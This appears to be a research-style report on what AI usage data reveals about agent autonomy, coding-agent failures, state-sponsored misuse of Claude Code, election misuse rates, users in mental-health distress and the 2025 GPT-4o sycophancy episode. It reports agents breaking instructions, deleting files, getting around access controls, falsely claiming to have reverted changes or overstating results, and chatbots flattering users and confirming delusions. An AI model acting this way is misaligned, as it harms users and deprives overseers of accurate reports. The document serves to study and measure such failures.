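### Whether models can handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is true, agents could become much more independent without any new model, because users supervised them less. Anthropic offers three pieces of evidence.

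The longest turns grew steadily, with no jumps when new models came out. This suggests that people needed time to discover what a model could do, or that the product was improving. The trend doesn't show how much unused ability remained, and it covers only one turn in a thousand.

Second, among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, since staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. If so, Claude's autonomy was keeping pace with its ability.

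The third piece of evidence is a comparison with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile of working time in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR measured how long a person would need, and an agent might finish the same task in half an hour. A 50% success rate also doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised if a failure could delete a database.

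None of these studies ran a proper test, which would randomly give similar users more or less control over the same tasks and compare the results, including the damage. The closest evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who divided sessions by who wrote the code that the developer finally saved to the project.

| | Human wrote all of it | Both wrote some | Agent wrote over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
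| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of the agent's code that survived | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| New security flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Median cost of AI use per 100 saved lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |

More of the agent's code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but this may only mean that users checked it less. That code also had almost four times as many new security flaws per line as human-written code. Differences between projects might partly explain this, since people may leave a weekend experiment to an agent but write a payment system themselves. The share of code an agent writes is also an imperfect measure of its autonomy, because users corrected or rejected its work after about 46% of prompts in each of the three groups of sessions.

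The case for longer independent runs would be stronger if agents reliably stopped when they were unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in the public Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two teams may have counted different things as a question. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason Claude stopped, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

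The evidence indicates that models can run for longer than most users let them, but nobody has shown that the extra work would be as safe as the work they do now.

### Longer and parallel tasks in Codex

Users are already relaxing their control in one sense, by giving agents larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's agent Codex, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. A classifier estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

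This measure can rise even if the typical request doesn't change, because someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one. But if the share of large requests had stayed constant, users would have needed to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole increase, so some of it probably reflects more ambitious requests. The estimates come from 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They describe what people asked Codex to do, which it may not have finished.

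The next table compares individuals, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff in June 2026. Its last row comes from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. "Skills" are reusable instructions that let an agent repeat a procedure.

| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of text produced by ChatGPT and Codex, in tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
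| Codex users who used a skill during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Growth in non-developer users since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |

The growth figures look enormous partly because few people outside software development used Codex in August 2025. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'. Fewer than 1% of individuals who used either product in a four-week period used Codex.

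OpenAI's staff have training, unlimited use of Codex and colleagues who build it, so other companies may never use agents in the same way. But their use does show how much agent work one person could have to supervise. The median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while the heaviest 1% of users had recently averaged about 71 hours a day or more, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Some of that time may be waiting, because Johnston and colleagues counted pauses of up to 30 minutes as running time, but it is still more than one person can watch.

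Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted by supervising several agents at once. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most developers found supervision demanding even when the agent had reduced their workload. The amount of autonomy they allowed varied much more between developers than between activities. A company therefore can't infer from the kind of task alone how closely its staff supervise agents.

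The spread of agents beyond software could make good supervision harder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt. When people seemed new to the subject, 15% of sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% when people had at least intermediate knowledge.

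Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer, which is encouraging for an accountant who automates accounts. But a crash quickly reveals an error in a program, while an error in a contract may go unnoticed for years.

### Requests to act and their effects

A provider often sees an agent's request to act but not its effect. For example, when a customer's agent asks to send a refund email, the customer's software might send it at once, hold it for a manager, or discard it because the exchange is a test. The software could return "sent" to the model in all three cases, and the provider's records would be identical. Researchers rely on this when they simulate tools to test a new model.

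The estimate of human involvement could be too high or too low. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, perhaps because an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit. But it also says that customers may review an agent's work later, outside the traffic it can observe. If many do, the true figure could exceed that limit.

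Anthropic counted each call separately, so an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer. The later study of 400,000 sessions left out non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and supervision may be weakest there.

Even a complete session can end before the harm appears. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud storage for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database costing $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for storage that should have cost about $30. In the provider's records, the session would probably have looked successful.

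### Failures reported on GitHub

To find such cases, Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about software, from the pages of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. They also screened 68,816 papers from 22 leading conferences and journals, dated 2020 to 2025, and kept 185 that reported failures of AI-written code.

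They sorted the failures into 33 types under seven headings, including system safety, security and privacy, and trust and transparency. One incident could count under several types. The table compares some of the most frequent failures with two that researchers had studied more.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 2 |
| Deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 0 |
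| Getting around access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Losing track of the project's state or earlier instructions | 89 | 1 |
| Claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 | 0 |
| Inventing software packages that don't exist | 1 | 6 |
| Violating copyright | 1 | 10 |

In one incident, a developer told Claude to add new code without changing existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely said it had undone the change. The researchers label such unsupported claims "deception" without implying that the model intended to mislead. They rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity.

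The comparison with research papers is weaker than the zero counts make it appear. The study's table also lists no papers on insecure code, although its review of related work cites several studies of that problem. The counts therefore seem to depend heavily on how the researchers searched for and labelled papers. Agents with broad access to people's computers were also new for most of the period, so there was little time for papers about them to appear. The broader conclusion still seems right, because a benchmark that checks only whether the final code works would miss an agent that deleted someone's files along the way.

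Like other incident reports, these can't show how often agents fail. More than 65% of the incidents arose from fixing bugs or from setup and configuration, while fixing broken code and operating software together made up about 43% of Anthropic's sessions. These tasks may therefore be riskier than others, but the categories don't match exactly, and people may be more likely to report a broken system than a badly written document.

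Researchers can use complete transcripts to measure how often agents fail in ways that are visible in the text. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and its own coding work. According to Baumann and colleagues, the group found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The rate could be quite different in a company's private code, because the developers in SWE-chat had agreed to publish their sessions.

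## How usage data exposes deliberate misuse

The developers in SWE-chat agreed to let researchers study their sessions. People who use a model for fraud or espionage, by contrast, try to make their requests look ordinary, and in a single conversation they often succeed. But a provider can compare millions of conversations, including those from accounts that seem unrelated.

### Patterns across accounts

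In its 2024 paper on Clio, Anthropic describes a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude.ai to write search engine spam, which spammers publish in bulk to raise their websites' rankings. A single request, such as one for 300 words about garden furniture, looks harmless, and many honest shop owners make similar ones. Anthropic noticed the abuse only when it looked at many conversations together, and then banned the accounts.

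Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary accounts would phrase a request in a particular odd way. Among 5,000 new accounts, a provider would expect at most one to use that phrasing. If 60 do, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent, but they can be connected for innocent reasons. Sixty students may have received the same exercise from their teacher, or 60 people may have copied a prompt from a popular video. The provider therefore needs further evidence, such as accounts that all opened within an hour of each other and send requests at a steady pace day and night.

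The method works best against abuse that needs volume, because someone who wants a single dangerous answer leaves no cluster. It also works only on the part of an operation that the provider can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the instructions for the videos, but another company may have seen only a series of requests for short films.

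### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more serious case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code as an agent to break into computer networks. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

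The operators chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak the operation produced thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than a person could type them.

As in other attacks split into small requests, many of the steps would have looked harmless on their own. According to Anthropic, sustained activity eventually exposed the operation. The group had therefore been at work for some time before anyone noticed.

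Anthropic then spent about ten days finding out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Banning an account early protects the next victim but also warns the operators, who may abandon their other accounts before the provider has found them. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

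The investigators could not rely on the logs alone because Claude often overstated its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Developers complain about the same problem on GitHub, and it hindered the attackers too. An agent's report of a successful theft is therefore weak evidence that one occurred. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 attempts.

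Even so, the company learned things that an ordinary incident report would have missed, because a victim can describe only the attack on its own network, if it notices one at all. The company could see that the same group was behind all the attacks, and it could warn organisations that did not know they were targets.

### What the 2026 threat reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says the method it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The company no longer treats the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

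In one case, a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage automated most of its work with AI, from setting up fake websites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its human operator mainly adjusted the instructions. Anthropic found more than 20 target organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones, though some appeared only in the group's plans.

This account has some outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft had published its own description of how the group attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi network. Anthropic's report also lists indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other companies can look for in their own systems.

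Another set of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. During several break-ins, the attackers stole the victims' API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach an AI model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such requests seem to come from a legitimate business customer, so the provider can only notice the theft if it sees a change in the customer's behaviour. Anthropic designed its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly to detect such changes.

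More of OpenAI's cases involve deception. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers romance scams and several covert influence operations, including a Chinese one. In a shorter summary of these cases, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI stresses that attackers combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The Chinese operator also used more than one AI model. OpenAI can remove an attacker's ChatGPT account, but the fake websites and social media profiles stay online until another company acts.

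### Why a list of cases is not a rate

As with other incident reports, these cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic explicitly warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. The September report is therefore not evidence that state espionage makes up a large part of Claude's misuse.

Larger collections are also limited to the misuse that companies detect. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts (560) had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Malware is probably easier to recognise than a fraudster's polite email, so this share may be higher among banned accounts than among all malicious ones.

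The number of accounts a provider bans depends on both how many malicious accounts there are and what share of them it detects, so a rise in bans does not prove that misuse is rising. If a provider bans 400 accounts one year and 800 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have become twice as good at finding it. The reports seldom give the total traffic, and no provider can count the cases it missed.

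The same uncertainty applies when a company finds little misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and its only case involving them was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic credits the models' strong safeguards, which may well have helped, but attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or some of their activity may have gone unnoticed.

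### The 2026 election sample

To estimate a rate, a provider must sample from all conversations, not only suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses such a sample of 250,000 conversations. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), they were randomly sampled from US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September 2026. The table converts the published shares into approximate numbers of conversations.

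| Type of conversation | Share of the sample | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking Claude whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that violate Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The headline rate of 0.002% therefore rests on about five conversations out of 250,000. If Anthropic drew many samples of this size from traffic with the same true rate, some would by chance contain two violations and others nine. Five cases are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 47 per million.

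The number could be even smaller. EconoTimes notes that the 0.01% for voting recommendations is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample may have contained one violation or none.

The rate also looks lower because Anthropic divided the violations by all conversations, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. Five violations among the 1,275 conversations about elections would be about 0.4%, or one in 255. This higher figure is more useful for judging how often conversations about elections involve abuse.

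This difference mattered as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If one in 255 of those had still broken the rules, violations would have risen to about 0.02% of all conversations, even though people discussing elections were no more likely to break the rules. Anthropic says misuse remained rare, which is compatible with either figure.

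The denominator also differs from the one used for the previous election. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity was less than 0.5% of overall use and rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. Those figures included API traffic, much of which comes from software unrelated to voting. The newer figures exclude API traffic, which may explain part of the apparent growth.

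The sample is most informative about ordinary people in the United States who ask Claude for something improper, such as a misleading leaflet, and much less informative about organised campaigns. A foreign group that targets American voters would normally not appear among US conversations. A domestic group could use the API, or send requests that each look acceptable, as the search-engine spammers did.

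A random sample could miss even a fairly large operation. Suppose Claude had 50 million US consumer conversations in that week and one network accounted for 2,000 of them. Only about ten of the 250,000 sampled conversations would come from that network. An investigator who searched all the traffic for repeated patterns would have a much better chance of finding it, but this would again identify a case without showing how common such misuse is. A provider needs both methods, even if the sample shows a low rate of misuse.

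### Where banned users go

When a provider bans a malicious user, that person may give up. They may also open a new account, move to a competitor, run an open-weight model or buy access from a reseller. Researchers call this displacement. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Russian influence operation that the company had banned before, so the earlier ban had evidently not discouraged its operators.

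Suppose 1,000 attackers use one provider's model and the provider bans 800 of them. If 300 give up and 500 switch to an open-weight model, misuse on the platform falls by 80%, but the number of attackers worldwide falls by only 30%. The provider can measure only the first drop from its own data.

Resold access distorts the count of offenders even on the provider's own platform. A reseller might sell hundreds of customers access to a few accounts, some of them stolen, and a provider that counts accounts would record only a handful of offenders. After a wave of bans, the number of malicious accounts could fall sharply while the same people kept using the model through someone else's account.

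In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks, warned about both routes. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine agent software that others built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

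Attackers who move to an open-weight model may have to accept a weaker one. In an independent evaluation cited in a Lawfare article, the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with the leading American models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A ban can therefore still make an attack harder. But the NCSC's finding suggests the disadvantage is often small, because an attacker who relies on old weaknesses doesn't need the best model.

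The security company CrowdStrike is also tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, according to its analyst Eric Loui, quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Good supporting software can turn even older open models, such as DeepSeek's, into powerful tools. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the operator gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

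None of this proves that bans caused the rise. The NCSC did not say how many attacks it had counted, and some of the attackers may never have used a commercial model under their own names. Victims may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. But the warning is a strong reason not to treat a provider's falling misuse figures as a measure of the threat to everyone else. A hospital that wants to know whether it faces more attacks would learn more from the NCSC's incident reports than from any one company's list of banned accounts.

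## Harm to users and failures that nobody reports

Someone whose chatbot has encouraged a delusion may think the conversation went well and so see no reason to report it, unlike a hospital that finds an intruder in its network. To find this kind of harm, providers have begun to search ordinary conversations for signs of distress and misplaced trust.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of three problems in a given week. The Decoder calculated the numbers of people from those percentages and ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

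| Problem | Sign that OpenAI counted | Weekly users | People | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | Explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total lies somewhere between 1.2 million and 3 million.

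The two percentages for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them might count toward the share of messages but not the share of users. OpenAI did not publish the number of people who express suicidal thoughts of any kind, but it is probably higher than 1.2 million.

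A yearly total is also hard to estimate from a weekly figure. With 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week, the total for the year must lie between 560,000, if they are the same people every week, and about 29 million, if they are different people each week. A provider would need to know roughly where in that range the total falls, because people with a long illness need different help from people having a brief episode.

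Because these categories are rare, false alarms could make up much of each figure, and OpenAI's post gives no error rates that outsiders could use to correct the estimates. The classifiers can also miss people, such as someone in a manic episode who only asks for help with a business plan.

Some mental health professionals think OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). That range doesn't contradict the 0.07%, because it includes everyone who might be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, and most of them are not in crisis in any given week.

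When OpenAI published the estimates, it also reported that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler's warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

OpenAI did not publish how often answers fell short in real conversations before the reduction. If 10% of answers to people with signs of psychosis or mania fell short, a 65% reduction would lower that to 3.5%. About 20,000 people a week would then still get a bad answer, assuming each received one answer. If the starting rate was 40%, the number would be about 78,000.

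The improvement also looks smaller when people judge it. On difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI's automated grader rated 92% of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5, which is an 89% drop in bad answers. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a drop of only 39%. The two comparisons used different baselines, so the gap doesn't prove that the grader was too generous. The clinicians' judgements were also uncertain, because they agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the topic.

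OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. If the earlier rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would have shown signs of suicidal planning. In a later post, OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. That figure again measures the model's answers, not how many people need them.

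OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, measured how long they used ChatGPT. They averaged under 15 minutes a day, and less than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A few teenagers could still be seriously harmed even if average use is low, since a teenager can describe a suicide plan in one minute.

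Parental alerts may be an unreliable measure of distress, because an outside test suggests that they often fail. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that only accounts with several weeks of such conversations produced an alert. A count of alerts would therefore miss many teenagers in their first crisis.

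### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that can affect people who are not ill. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. It is rarely possible to tell from a chat log what someone truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of harm, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe.

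| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

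The researchers used Clio to analyse a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

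The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of some kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A companion app built on the same model could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.ai.

In one group of severe cases, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using words like "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. The "severe" rating alone doesn't separate the two, because its definition could cover a made-up reference as well as a delusion that Claude confirmed.

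More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a fairly lenient test, since a model that always rated moderate cases as severe would also pass. The screening model missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or signs of a vulnerable user.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message Claude had written, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell Claude. That is plausible, although false alarms could also have made the measured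 rates too high.

In feedback submitted on Claude.ai, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. New Claude models came out that month, but different people may also have started submitting feedback.

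### Why logs cannot show what caused the harm

Neither company's figures show that a chatbot made anyone ill or dependent, because people who were already distressed may seek out a chatbot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are lonely, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood. If 30 of the 100 lonely users and 90 of the other 900 use it heavily, then 25% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 8% of lighter users. A researcher who saw only these percentages might conclude that heavy use tripled the risk of loneliness.

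The same problem affects a finding by Sharma and colleagues that signs of actual harm were more common when users were vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude. Vulnerability may make people easier to mislead, or a harmful conversation may leave them more distressed. A single model also judged both vulnerability and harm from the same text, so dramatic writing could have raised both scores.

Logs also omit most of what happens after a conversation. ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet. He had no history of mental illness, and it took him about three weeks to stop believing this, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had no record of his conversation with Gemini. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations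 with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. They learned of these outcomes through their reporting. A search of the logs might have found the conversations without revealing the hospital stays or deaths.

A log is better evidence of how the chatbot behaved. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed four weeks of conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, the model also set limits or referred users to outside help more often. A test with one scripted crisis message would miss such a change. But the conversations can't show whether a referral helped.

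### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In late 2024, after introducing a more human-sounding voice mode, OpenAI worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how ChatGPT affected its users. One part of the project combined conversation data with survey answers from more than 4,000 users. The heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, including pet names for the chatbot. Because these people used ChatGPT for their own reasons, the researchers could see who had emotional conversations in normal life, but not how those conversations affected them.

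The other part was a month-long trial with 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned them text or voice at random, so any large difference between the groups at the end would probably have come from the voice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference, and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

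That second result comes from a randomised trial, but the researchers didn't randomise how long participants chatted. Lonely people may have chosen to chat more, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of heavy use. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it also couldn't show whether people would have been better off without it.

The trial was also far too small to study psychosis. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Researchers need large-scale logs to find such rare cases and a trial to test common effects such as loneliness.

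The safety researchers proposed that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI did not act on the idea for months. The criticism was fair with respect to causes, but a reminder is easy to add. OpenAI could have gathered the missing evidence by showing it to a random half of the people in long sessions.

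ChatGPT now has such reminders. In its report on teenagers, OpenAI noted that nearly half of those who saw one paused or ended the conversation within five minutes, and presented this as evidence that its measures work. But some would have stopped anyway. The reminder has hardly any effect if 45% of similar teenagers stop within five minutes without one, and a large effect if only 10% do.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

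On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

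The update had done well on nearly every check, with generally good scores on fixed tests of mathematics, coding and chat. It was among the candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Those given the new model preferred its answers and were more likely to return every day.

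The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy among themselves. OpenAI weighed these vague impressions against good numbers and released the model.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured users' approval, which the model had already learned to win from similar feedback in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

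A/B tests also report averages, which hide harm to a small group. At the rate OpenAI later published, about 70 people in a test of 100,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if all 70 stopped using ChatGPT, the share of people who returned would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If the model encouraged their delusions, they might well return more often, which would count as a success in the test.

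Users noticed the flattery almost immediately and complained about it online. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

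Complaints alerted OpenAI this time because the flattery was crude enough to annoy people. An earlier sign had come from satisfied users. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

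The version that OpenAI restored was also from March, and Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. This shows another weakness of A/B tests, which may miss a fault that the old and new models share.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Ratings and return visits are weak warnings of harm, and a company that treats them as targets may return to the behaviour that caused it.

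### Failures without a complaint

Users also don't complain about many ordinary mistakes. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing explicit and adversarial conversations and requests that the chatbot had immediately refused.

Three AI models marked each turn with signals such as "user corrects AI" or "false confidence". Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a summary of these signals and decided whether the conversation had failed. A failure was visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or repeating the request.

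By this measure, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Of those conversations, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a system that relies on complaints would catch only 12% of failures. Such a system would also flag the conversations with both kinds, so it could find up to 21% of the conversations that went wrong, though not every failure in them. The researchers sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation could fall under several.

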